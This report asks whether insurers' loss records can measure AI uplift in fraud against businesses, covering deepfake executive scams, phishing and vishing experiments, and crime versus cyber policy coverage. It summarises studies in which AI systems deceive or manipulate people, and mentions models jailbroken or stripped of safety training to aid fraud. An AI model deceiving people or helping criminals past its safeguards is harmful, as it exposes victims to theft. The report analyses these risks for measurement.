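# Can insurance loss data show whether AI is increasing fraud?

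## What AI uplift is and what insurers record

Insurance loss data are insurers' records of the policies they sell and the losses they pay for. Cyber and crime policies can both cover a business that criminals trick into sending them money, so their records are relevant to whether artificial intelligence (AI) is making such fraud more frequent or more costly. Researchers call the help that AI gives an attacker "uplift". Experiments have found that AI can help people deceive others, but they do not measure the money stolen, which insurers record. The fraud at issue is fraud against policyholders, not false claims made to insurers.

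### From a Teams call to the insurer's ledger

*AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes a real claim that the cyber insurer Coalition handled in 2026. That year, an employee joined a Microsoft Teams call about a confidential acquisition in Asia with what appeared to be the chief executive of the company's parent organisation, but was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The employee then dealt with a non-existent outside law firm that was supposed to help with the deal, signed a fake non-disclosure agreement, verified the payment instructions with the supposed legal adviser and sent $190,000 to a bank account in Hong Kong.

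A company that discovers such a theft sends its insurer a notification, which is a report of an incident that may lead to a claim. A claim is a request for payment under the policy. An adjuster investigates the claim and recommends a settlement, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Meanwhile, the insurer sets money aside for what it expects to pay. Its incurred loss is the amount it has paid plus the amount it has set aside, and this figure changes as the adjuster learns more. Some insurers count every notification as a claim, so two insurers with the same customers and the same thefts can publish different claim totals.

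The incurred loss can also differ greatly from the sum stolen. A policyholder pays the insurer a premium to take on part of the risk. The retention is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything. A sublimit caps payment for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. DeField, Weeks and Moore (2026), in *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help*, write that sublimits for fraudulent transfers are often $250,000 or less, and give the example of a $100,000 sublimit under a $1 million retention. With that policy, a company that lost $190,000 would collect nothing. The other policy terms below are invented to show how much the recorded loss for the same theft can vary.

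| Terms, for a theft of $190,000 | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 retention, no sublimit that matters | $165,000 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 retention, $100,000 sublimit | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| Same terms, and a bank returns $120,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 |
| $1 million retention, $100,000 sublimit | $0 | $190,000 |

Recoveries like those in the third row are common enough to matter. Coalition recovered $21.8 million in stolen funds during 2025, an average of $202,000 per incident, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Policy conditions matter too. DeField and her co-authors note that some policies require employees to confirm a change of bank details by a separate call or email, and that a company whose staff skip this step may lose its cover. The employee in the Teams case confirmed the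 instructions with the criminals themselves, and whether that would satisfy such a condition depends on its wording.

### Use, uplift and extra harm

People use "AI fraud" to mean three different quantities: how often criminals use AI, how much it increases an attacker's success, and how much more harm results.

Most published figures concern the use of AI. The news site PPC Land reported that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints referring to AI in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints to the centre and 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The count leaves out victims who never noticed the AI and includes any who would have lost the money to an ordinary phone call.

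Uplift is the increase in what an attacker achieves with AI, compared with the same attacker without it. Researchers usually express it as a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) divides the performance of a person with AI by the performance of the person alone:

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a narrower measure, "efficacy uplift", which is the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the baseline probability. This ratio doesn't measure how much money is lost. If a criminal could not have imitated a chief executive without AI, the baseline probability is zero and the ratio is infinite, however little the criminal steals.

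The word "uplift" also presupposes an improvement, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, but access to AI may leave performance unchanged or reduce it. The paper prefers "treatment effect", which covers a change in either direction. "Uplift" is still the usual term in AI safety, and it is harmless as long as zero and negative values remain possible answers.

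For losses the natural measure is a difference. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a model argument that an AI developer might make for releasing a system, defines uplift as the risk with the AI assistant deployed minus the existing risk without it, and mentions financial damage as one possible unit. Extended from one company's assistant to all the AI that criminals use, this gives real-world uplift:

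$$\text{real-world uplift} = \text{harm that occurred} - \text{harm that would have occurred without AI}$$

A hypothetical example shows how much the three quantities can differ. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a group of insured companies, 2% succeed, and each success brings in $100,000. That makes 20 thefts and $2 million in losses. Now suppose criminals use AI in half of the attempts, and it raises the success rate of those attempts to 3%. The 500 attempts with AI produce 15 thefts and the 500 without it produce 10, for a total of 25 thefts and $2.5 million. Criminals used AI in 60% of the thefts. The efficacy uplift is 1.5 (3% divided by 2%). The real-world uplift is five thefts, or $500,000, so the AI-attributable share, meaning the fraction of losses that would not have happened without AI, is 20%. Adding up the losses from all thefts that involved AI would give $1.5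 million, three times the extra harm.

AI may also increase the number of attempts. If it leaves the success rate at 2% but makes each attempt so cheap that criminals make 2,000 instead of 1,000, the efficacy uplift is 1, meaning no uplift, but losses double. Woods sees the greatest immediate impact in this kind of effect, where attackers can automate methods they already had. Defenders change their behaviour as well. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* predicts more successful attacks as AI improves, but only if defences do not improve with it. Companies that hear about deepfakes may start to phone back before they pay, which would also stop some frauds that did not involve AI. Real-world uplift includes such reactions, so it can be smaller than an experiment on attackers alone would suggest.

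### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe real-world uplift directly, because it is the difference between how much fraud occurs when criminals have AI and how much would have occurred without it. Criminals had AI in 2026, so that year's records cover only the first amount, and any figure for the second is an estimate.

The deepfake was plainly part of the deception in the Teams case, but the plot is older than the technology. In October 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US public companies, reported on nine companies that had lost money to email fraud. Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues, in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, summarise how one version worked. Criminals posed as executives in emails to finance staff and told them to work with an outside attorney, who directed large transfers to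 foreign accounts. The emails stressed urgency and secrecy, and often described foreign deals that were unusual for the company. In another scheme, criminals hacked into suppliers' email accounts and changed the payment details. Across the two schemes, the nine companies lost nearly $100 million that they did not recover, and one of them lost more than $45 million.

So criminals using a false executive, an imaginary deal abroad and a helpful lawyer could steal far more than $190,000 without any deepfake. If this employee would have paid in response to an email alone, the uplift in this case is zero, even though the criminals used AI from the start. If the employee would have refused, the uplift may be the full $190,000, or less if the criminals would otherwise have spent the time robbing someone else. An adjuster can't tell from the claim file what the employee or the criminals would have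 done without AI.

In a much larger case with the same structure, federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment in November 2026 alleging that the defendants and others used AI to mimic chief executives and took about $129 million in a scheme against thousands of companies. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes one of the emails, which an employee of a New York investment bank received in October 2024. It appeared to be from the chief executive and came with a non-disclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer. Even if prosecutors prove every allegation, we still won't know how much of the $129 million AI added.

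Experimenters create the missing comparison by assigning people at random to work with or without AI. Insurers cannot do that with criminals, so they have to compare periods, types of loss or groups of policyholders. In these comparisons, a change that coincides with the use of AI may have some other cause, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about AI in organisations.

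### Frequency and severity

An insurer's records do at least allow a precise account of the term that did happen. Exposure is the amount of insured risk, usually counted in policy-years (one policy in force for one year) or in the revenue of the insured companies. Frequency is the number of claims divided by the policies in force over a period. Severity is the average cost per claim. With $X$ policy-years, $N$ claims and total losses $L$, the expected loss per policy is

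$$\frac{L}{X} = \frac{N}{X} \times \frac{L}{N} = \text{frequency} \times \text{severity}$$

Actuaries call the left-hand side the pure premium because it is what an insurer would have to charge to cover losses, before adding expenses and profit.

Coalition's figures for business email compromise, in which a criminal enters or imitates a business email account, show why both frequency and severity are needed. Risk & Insurance reported that in 2025 the frequency of these claims rose 15% to 0.47%, or 47 claims for every 10,000 policies, while severity fell 28% to $27,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about $127 per policy. The percentage changes imply that the year before, frequency was about 0.41% and severity was $37,500, for an expected loss of about $153 per policy. Attacks that led to claims became more common while the expected loss per policy fell by 17%, so whether this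 fraud increased depends on whether it is measured by incidents or by money.

Frequency and severity also depend on how the insurer counts claims, although their product, the loss per policy, does not. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a standard textbook for actuaries, gives the example of 7,500 claims with $18.75 million of reported losses, which makes a severity of $2,500. It adds that the insurer must decide whether to include claims that it closed without payment. If there were 2,500 of those, including them would raise the frequency by a third, lower the severity to $1,875, and leave the loss per policy unchanged. An insurer that changed its counting rule between two years could therefore report a jump in claims frequency even if fraud had not increased.

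### What a rise due to AI would look like

Insurance records have advantages over other evidence of AI fraud. A company has to prove its loss to be paid, and an adjuster reviews the proof for an insurer that has an incentive not to overpay. The insurer also knows how many policies it had in force, including those with no claims. The FBI's complaint count has no such denominator, and a rise in complaints may mean that there are more victims or only that more victims report.

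If AI is increasing fraud, claims that start with social engineering (deceiving a person into giving access, information or money) should be more frequent or more severe, relative to exposure, than they would have been without it. The increase should be larger for these claims than for losses in which AI gives criminals little help, and it should follow the spread of capable tools. Automation of the kind Woods describes would mainly raise the frequency of claims, and might lower their severity as criminals start to pursue smaller targets. Convincing deepfakes of executives might instead raise severity by leading to larger transfers. The Teams theft was about a third larger than Coalition's average loss of $141,000 from funds transfer fraud in 2025, but a single case cannot establish a trend.

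Several other things would produce the same pattern. An insurer that raised its sublimit from $100,000 to $250,000 would have paid $165,000 instead of $100,000 for the same crime in the second row of the table above. After a well-publicised deepfake theft, the companies most at risk may be the ones that hurry to buy cover. Insurers call this adverse selection, and it raises claims per policy even if crime across the economy is flat. Criminals also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. Leeann Nicolo, who directs Coalition's incident response company, told Hurley (2026) that the biggest development in the insurer's recent claims was phone calls in which criminals who have researched a company pose as its bank and talk an employee into handing over account access or money. A fluent caller with good notes can do this without AI.

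A fall in claims doesn't rule out an increase in fraud due to AI either. Coalition's *Bank Impersonation* reports that the frequency of funds transfer fraud claims, in which a company sends money to a criminal's account on false instructions, fell 18% in 2025. If better controls would have cut the frequency by 30% without AI, then AI made these claims about 17% more frequent than they would otherwise have been.

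## From laboratory results to an expected rise in losses

To look for an effect of AI, an insurer needs some idea of how big it might be. The most direct evidence comes from experiments, most of them since 2024, in which researchers tried AI-assisted deception on volunteers and sometimes compared it with deception by humans. The experiments measured clicks, trust, changes of belief and whether people gave away made-up passwords. They did not measure money lost to fraud, because researchers cannot ethically defraud their participants. Several more steps have to follow a click on a link before an insurer loses money.

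### The chain from attempt to loss

For a criminal to profit from a deception, the message has to arrive, the recipient has to believe it and then pay, and the bank must fail to get the money back. The total loss from $N$ attempts is therefore a product:

$$\text{loss} = N \times d \times s \times p \times (1 - r) \times A$$

Here $d$ is the share of attempts that reach their target, $s$ is the share of those that deceive the person, $p$ is the share of deceived people who pay, $r$ is the share of the money that victims recover, and $A$ is the average amount sent.

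Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts on a group of insured companies. Half get through, 10% of those deceive an employee, and 40% of the deceived employees pay, which makes 20 thefts. If each theft takes $100,000 and banks recover a quarter of the money, the companies lose $1.5 million. Now suppose AI raises the share of employees deceived from 10% to 15%. If nothing else changed, thefts would also rise by half, to 30. But the 25 extra employees may be warier than the 50 whom an ordinary message would have fooled. If only 20% of them pay, there are five more thefts, a rise of 25% rather than 50%.

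### Emails and clicks

The experiment with the clearest comparison groups is now two years old. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups and sent each person one phishing email. In the control group, which received an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked on the link. The click rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a human could correct.

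So AI multiplied clicks by 4.5 or made no difference, depending on the comparison. The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a fairly large difference between the AI and the experts. Their tasks also differed slightly, because the AI tailored each email to one person while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group. Heiding and colleagues expect the experts' email to do worse with a larger and more varied audience.

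The story in a phishing email can matter as much as who writes it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing simulations, includes a field experiment in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. A threat about course registration got 37.3% of recipients to click, 2.8 times the average of 13.3% across all eight versions. A ratio between click rates for AI and human emails therefore means little without knowing which human email was used for comparison.

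*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a much larger test, in which a university sent its 9,129 employees simulated phishing emails, some written by OpenAI's GPT-4 and some by a communications professional. The two sets of emails were about equally effective. The university recorded not only who clicked the link but also who typed information into the page it opened.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked. The study shows that AI-written emails can get older people to click, but not whether they do so more often than human-written emails, because it didn't test any.

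Two studies from 2026 measure even earlier steps toward a loss. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than samples of real phishing. *Engineered Persuasion* compares AI-written messages at four levels of workplace detail and measures whether people say they would open the link.

The delivered share, $d$, remains almost untested. The university let its simulated emails bypass the filters, and Heiding and colleagues edited their control email until every email program they tried accepted it. Heiding and Lermen argue that AI will help phishing get through, because it can word every email differently and many filters look for known wording. But AI can also improve the filters. In the 2024 study, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. It is not obvious which effect is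 larger.

The evidence for the paying share, $p$, is weaker. When Heiding and colleagues estimated the profits of phishing, they found no credible figure for how often a click leads to money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9%. The highest rate is 13 times the lowest, so the uncertainty in $p$ alone is larger than any effect of AI that an experiment has found.

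### Voices, trust and small sums of money

Many of the frauds that worry insurers happen by phone or video. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested 604 listeners with clones of 220 speakers and found that people are bad at recognising synthetic voices. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought they were the same person about 80% of the time. When the voices belonged to two different people who sounded similar, the typical listener made that mistake only 11% of the time. A separate group, asked whether a single voice was real, identified clones correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

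Accuracy was even lower in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), which put voices into short scam calls. The 22 participants classified 37.5% of the clips correctly, taking most of the AI clips for human and most of the human clips for AI. The exact figure is uncertain with so few people. Neither study asked listeners to do what the caller wanted, and whether a person believes a voice doesn't determine whether they comply.

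*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) did test whether people obey vishing (voice phishing) calls. An AI system phoned 240 people playing a company secretary, and 124 of them (52%) gave it sensitive information that the researchers had invented. Of the 60 participants told only to act professionally, 46 gave the information away, compared with 20 of the 60 who received the strongest warnings. But every caller was an AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI callers succeed more often than human ones. People playing a role may also give away a fictional password more readily than their own.

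*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, compares an AI system with human partners. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two strangers, unaware that one of them was an AI. They came to trust the AI more. On the last day each stranger asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI but only 18% for the human. The AI's rate was about 2.6 times as high, but in a group this small the difference is between roughly ten people and four. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers, with months of practice and under threat from their bosses, would probably do better.

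A large set of studies from Google DeepMind comes closer than any other experiment to measuring payment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. In the finance studies, participants learned about two invented investment funds, either by talking to the model Gemini 3 Pro or by reading cards that argued for one of the funds. They could then keep a small bonus, $1 for the Americans, or stake it on the strategy they had chosen. Participants who had talked to the AI were more likely to stake money than those who had read the cards. Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made no significant difference to this result.

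In the same project's studies of public policy and health, the AI also changed people's beliefs, but it did not significantly change their willingness to give up money. That fits the idea that deception and payment are separate steps, and an effect on one doesn't always carry over to the other. However, the stakes were tiny, and the AI was compared with a set of cards rather than a human swindler, who might have outdone it.

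### The expected ratio of successful frauds

To compare such results with claims, one needs to turn them into an expected number of frauds. Suppose that without AI criminals would make $N$ attempts, and that each would succeed with probability $b$, which combines delivery, deception and payment ($b = d \times s \times p$). With AI they make $vN$ attempts. They use AI in a share $u$ of these, which succeed $k$ times as often, and the rest succeed at the old rate. The number of successful frauds is then

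$$vN\,[\,u \times kb + (1-u) \times b\,]$$

Dividing this by $Nb$, the number without AI, gives the ratio of successful frauds:

$$R = v \times [1 + u(k-1)]$$

In the previous section's example, $u$ was 0.5 and $k$ was 1.5, which gives $R = 1.25$ if the number of attempts stays the same. If attempts double, $R = 2.5$. The AI-attributable share is $1 - 1/R$, so doubling attempts raises it from 20% to 60%.

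The ratio measures the change in the number of frauds, so the change in total losses also depends on the average loss per fraud. If attempts double because criminals start targeting smaller companies, the number of frauds rises by 150%, and the average loss falls by 40%, then total losses rise by 50%.

The experiments that compared AI with humans give values for $k$ only if we assume that the effect at one link carries through the whole chain. The last column of the table uses that generous assumption, and also assumes that AI is used in half of the attempts and that the number of attempts stays the same.

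| What people did | With AI | Without AI | $k$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked, AI email against ordinary phishing (Heiding and colleagues) | 54% | 12% | 4.5 | 2.75 |
| Clicked, AI email against human experts (Heiding and colleagues) | 54% | 54% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installed an app, AI partner against human partner (Gressel and colleagues) | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 1.8 |

There is at least an industry figure for $u$. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, cites a report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails analysed showed signs of AI use. If $u$ is that high and $k$ is 1.5, $R$ is about 1.4. But if $k$ is 1, the value of $u$ makes no difference, because criminals could write every email with AI and steal no more than before unless they also sent more emails.

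Chen and colleagues also repeat an industry claim that phishing with AI reaches click rates of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. The 2024 experiment produced the same two numbers, but human experts also reached 54% in it. Taking $k = 4.5$ from this comparison and $u = 0.826$ gives $R = 3.9$. A nearly fourfold rise would be hard to miss in an insurer's claims, and the frequencies that Coalition reported for 2025 changed by less than a fifth in either direction. A rise of a quarter would be harder to detect, since better defences could cancel it out and an insurer needs many claims to distinguish it from chance.

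### Why losses may rise by less

The value of 4.5 assumes that a criminal without AI would have sent a generic email. That may be right for beginners, but the people who persuade a finance department to make a six-figure transfer are often skilled. In the frauds that the Securities and Exchange Commission described in 2018, criminals took millions from single companies using only email. If criminals like these are the ones now using AI, the human experts are the better comparison, and $k$ may be close to 1 for the frauds that cost insurers most. The ratio of 2.6 from the romance experiment would also be smaller if the comparison were with experienced scammers.

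Once a victim is willing to send money, a scam operation still needs people to collect and launder it. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one operation, about 87% of the staff contacted victims and built trust, the work AI can most easily take over. Senior specialists handled the final step of taking the money, and managers also ran the laundering. If an operation has people and bank accounts for only 22 thefts a year, it can't commit more than 22, whether AI could bring it 25 willing victims or 50.

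This limit is probably not fixed, though. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that over four years criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams. An industry of that size can probably open more accounts if there are more victims.

Payment checks stop some frauds after the deception has worked. A retired physician aged 85, who was among those who clicked in the study of older volunteers, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently nearly lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. Such checks reduce losses, but they don't necessarily reduce $R$. If banks block 40% of fraudulent payments whether or not AI was involved, thefts fall by 40% both with AI and without it, and the ratio between the two stays the same. The ratio falls only if the checks work better against AI frauds, or if companies and banks introduced them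 because of AI.

Criminals also have limited time, and some will use AI to replace one kind of fraud with another. Suppose a gang stops sending fake invoices and starts impersonating executives with deepfakes. An insurer that counts only impersonation claims might record ten more of them and miss a drop of eight in invoice frauds. The net increase is two, so a ratio estimated for one kind of fraud can't be applied to fraud as a whole.

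AI companies' safeguards might limit both $u$ and $k$. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested 14 language models with requests for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that 88.5% of the responses were refusals or contained nothing a criminal could use directly, and that 5.6% contained material ready for use. Models that someone had modified to remove their safety training gave ready-to-use material in 22.5% of responses. The researchers conclude that text models give criminals fairly little uplift through information, unless the criminals work hard to get round the safeguards.

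The test behind that conclusion measured the help a model would give, not what a fraudster could achieve with it, because a second AI model graded the answers and there were no victims. As the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, the evaluation covered only text, and synthetic voices, images and video may give a different amount of help. Criminals also don't need to ask for anything that sounds criminal. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, routinely to polish and translate messages and draft replies.

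A randomised trial would be a better test of uplift. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. However, the trial's tasks were computer attacks, and no one has published an equivalent for fraud.

### Why losses may rise by more

Experiments on $k$ hold the number of attempts fixed, usually at one email or one conversation per participant, so they don't measure $v$. AI may have its largest effect on $v$. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a person and write a tailored email by hand. That labor costs about $20 at the average US wage they used, or $3 at the Russian one. Their automated system did the same task for roughly four cents.

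Conversations have also become cheap. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play both seller and buyer in a common marketplace scam, in which the buyer pays a delivery fee for a free item that never comes. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), though one model refused every time when playing the seller. The test cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. The success rate is weak evidence about human buyers. Even among the simulated buyers, those instructed not to trust strangers paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, compared with 87% or more for the others. The low cost matters more here because, as Squire notes, the price of human labour has traditionally limited this kind of fraud.

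The insiders in the romance study, however, said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to AI models. These findings can both be true, because romance scams take weeks of chat, while Squire's successful scams were usually over by the third exchange. Model prices may also have changed since the interviews. If AI is already cheaper for short scams but not yet for long ones, $v$ will rise at different times for different frauds.

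AI also lets criminals reach people they could not reach before. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT to write in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. If a gang could not write Italian without AI, $k$ is infinite for its attacks on Italian companies, so it makes more sense to count those attacks as additional attempts. An insurer in a country that foreign gangs used to leave alone could see a much larger rise in losses than any experiment in English would predict. Effects may also differ between countries for other reasons. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons.

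The experiments may also be out of date. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write their emails, and the romance study used a model only one version newer. Both are far behind the best systems of late 2026. Stronger models could raise $k$ above 1 even against experts, though nobody has repeated the 2024 comparison with them. Heiding and Lermen also point out that their volunteers knew they were in a study about email and may have been unusually careful, which would make the 11% too low. In an experiment with a comparison group, though, the same caution would reduce clicks in both groups and might leave the ratio about right.

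Cheap attempts will show up in insurance records only if the resulting thefts exceed the policyholder's retention. Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful phishing attack earns a criminal $136, and the sellers in Squire's test asked for $70. A company with a $25,000 retention can't claim for losses this small, so even a tenfold increase in such frauds would leave its insurer's records unchanged. To estimate insured losses, $v$ has to count only attempts that could take more than the retention, and these usually still need research on the company, a plausible request and an account that can receive a large transfer.

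## Choosing the policies and datasets

Even a theft well above the retention can be hard to find in insurance data, because two kinds of policy might pay for it. A crime policy, also called a fidelity policy or bond, covers money lost through listed crimes such as employee theft and forgery. A cyber policy mainly covers the costs of attacks on computer systems, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. When an employee sends money to an impostor, neither policy clearly covers the loss, and often one insurer pays a small part and the other pays nothing.

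### One theft under two policies

Property Insurance Coverage Law (2026), a legal blog, describes a fraud against Blue Compass RV, which sells recreational vehicles. The company was paying a contractor in instalments for a new sales centre when it received an email, apparently from the contractor, with new bank details. Its next payment, of more than $1.25 million, went to a criminal. The company's crime policy had limits of $2 million for some crimes but only $100,000 for "deception fraud". The insurer paid $100,000, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the insurer owed nothing more.

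A cyber policy might have paid somewhat more. Perry & Perry Builders had one with a $250,000 limit for cybercrime. In December 2023 the company paid two fake steel invoices less than a minute apart, for a total of $874,864, and then argued that these were two claims and that it should collect $500,000. In March 2026 a federal court ruled that they were a single claim, which limited recovery to $250,000, less than a third of the money stolen, according to National Law Review's *Texas Federal Court Reinforces Single Limit for Social Engineering Loss* (2026).

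If Blue Compass had held both policies and both insurers had paid their full limits with no retention, the company would have recovered $350,000. A researcher who combined the two insurers' data would count two claims for one theft, but only 28% of the loss.

Holding both crime and cyber insurance may not help much. Insurance Law Alert's *Illinois Court Addresses Scope Of Coverage For Losses* (2025) describes a non-profit organisation that manages the estates of insolvent insurers. A hacker got into its finance chief's email account and asked employees to transfer money for new investments. They made eight transfers totalling about $6.85 million, and the organisation recovered only some of the money. Its crime insurer refused to pay because the bond excluded transfers made on emailed instructions, and the court agreed. Its cyber insurer accepted the claim under a social engineering clause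 with a $250,000 sublimit, about 4% of the sum sent. The court let the organisation continue to seek more under the cyber policy's computer fraud clause, so the recorded loss could still rise years after the theft.

### The wording that decides which insurer pays

Who transfers the money, where it goes and how the company verified the request can all affect a claim, according to a specialist at the broker HUB cited in *Wire fraud exposes the gaps between cyber and crime coverage* (Snape, 2026).

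The most important distinction is whether the criminal or an employee moved the money. National Law Review's *Social Engineering Fraud and Your Crime Policy* (2026) explains that a standard crime policy covers "computer fraud" (using a computer to cause a transfer) and "funds transfer fraud" (giving the bank fraudulent instructions). These clauses are likely to apply if a criminal logs in to the company's bank account and sends the money. They may not apply if an employee sends it, because many courts have ruled that the computer only carried a message, and some have ruled that the instruction to the bank was genuine. Coalition uses "funds transfer fraud" more broadly, to include payments by deceived employees, so two insurers' figures under that name may describe different crimes.

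Courts don't all agree on whether fraud directly causes a loss when an employee orders the payment. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit’s Fraudulent Payments Coverage Ruling Has Implications for Cyber Insurance Purchasers* (2022) reports on a property management company whose employee wired $200,000 after an email from someone posing as a superior. The appeals court held that the fraud had directly caused the loss.

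Many insurers now sell an add-on, or endorsement, that covers payments employees are tricked into making, but its limit is usually $25,000 to $250,000, according to National Law Review. If a criminal had broken into Blue Compass's bank account and taken the same $1.25 million, one of the $2 million limits might have covered all of it. Because the criminal tricked the company into paying, the insurer's loss was $100,000. So if AI leads criminals to trick employees instead of breaking into accounts, insurers' losses could fall even though criminals steal as much as before.

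A policy may also cover only money that belongs to the policyholder. RealPage, a company that handles payments between tenants and property managers, lost roughly $6 million to phishing. Its crime insurer covered the $1.07 million in fees that RealPage had earned, but not its clients' money. RealPage argued that it "held" that money for them. The appeals court ruled that the payment processor Stripe had held it, as Insurance Law Alert's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Coverage Denial For Phishing Loss* (2022) reports.

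Coverage can also depend on who the criminal pretends to be. A Mississippi law firm took on a new client, deposited a cheque from the client's supposed debtor and wired $158,425 to the client before the cheque bounced. According to Mondaq's *Mississippi Federal Court Finds Social Engineering Endorsement Required Pre-Existing Business Relationship*, the firm's cyber insurer paid nothing because the endorsement covered only impostors who posed as someone the firm already did business with, and this one had posed as a new client.

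A company may also make the confirming call that some policies require but get no answer. The chief executive of SJ Computers phoned a supplier about its new bank details, left a voicemail, and paid at the deadline without hearing back. According to Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss*, the company's crime policy had a $1 million limit for computer fraud and a $100,000 limit for social engineering, and the court refused to apply the higher limit. Under a policy that required confirmation, the company might not have received even the $100,000.

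National Law Review notes that an endorsement's definition of social engineering may leave out voice deepfakes and manipulated video. The insurance broker IMA (2026) reports that a small number of insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to crime and other financial policies. If such terms spread, insurers won't pay for the frauds in which AI is easiest to recognise.

Even when a policy is large, the insurer's loss may be only a small part of a very large theft. Insurance Business' *Cranbury fraud leaves $8.7m hole that a $5m policy may not fill* (2026) reports that a New Jersey township wired $26 million to criminals and that investigators froze two-thirds of it. Whether the policy covers any of the rest depends on its wording, but its $5 million limit caps the insurer's loss at about 19% of the amount sent.

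### What each dataset counts

The NAIC, the US insurance regulators' association, describes the same gap across the market in its 2026 report. According to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026), the report notes that standard cyber policies often exclude or sharply limit coverage for social engineering and funds transfer fraud, and that these losses often fall under a separate crime policy. Cyber data alone therefore miss much of the fraud, but nearly all the detailed public data are about cyber policies.

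The NAIC's cyber supplement, which US-based insurers file with their annual statements, has the widest coverage. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*, which covers 2024, lists the supplement's main contents as claims reported, premiums, losses, expenses and policies in force. The list doesn't include cause of loss, so the supplement can't show whether a loss came from a ransomware attack or from someone being tricked into transferring money.

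The supplement's claim and policy totals are also hard to interpret. In 2024 insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment and only 9,941 with payment, so the claim total mostly counts incidents for which the insurer made no claim payment. Hinton reports that endorsements, which add a little cyber cover to another policy, made up 62.8% of cyber policies in 2025 but only 3.9% of premium.

US premium totals can also rise when an insurer moves existing business into the country. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) attributes the apparent growth in 2025 premium to the insurer Beazley moving a block of business from an offshore company to the United States. The NAIC figures fit this explanation, since Beazley's premium in the supplement rose by about $386 million, slightly more than the increase for all US-based insurers together.

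Reports from single insurers have the detail that the supplement lacks. Coalition's covers more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. According to Business Insurance's *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* (2026), 31% of Coalition's 2025 claims were for business email compromise, 27% for funds transfer fraud and 21% for ransomware. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy-years. Cowbell's *Cyber Roundup 2026 Claims Report* (2026) mostly uses incidents from the last 18 months, so if Cowbell does the same every year, consecutive reports will share six months of incidents.

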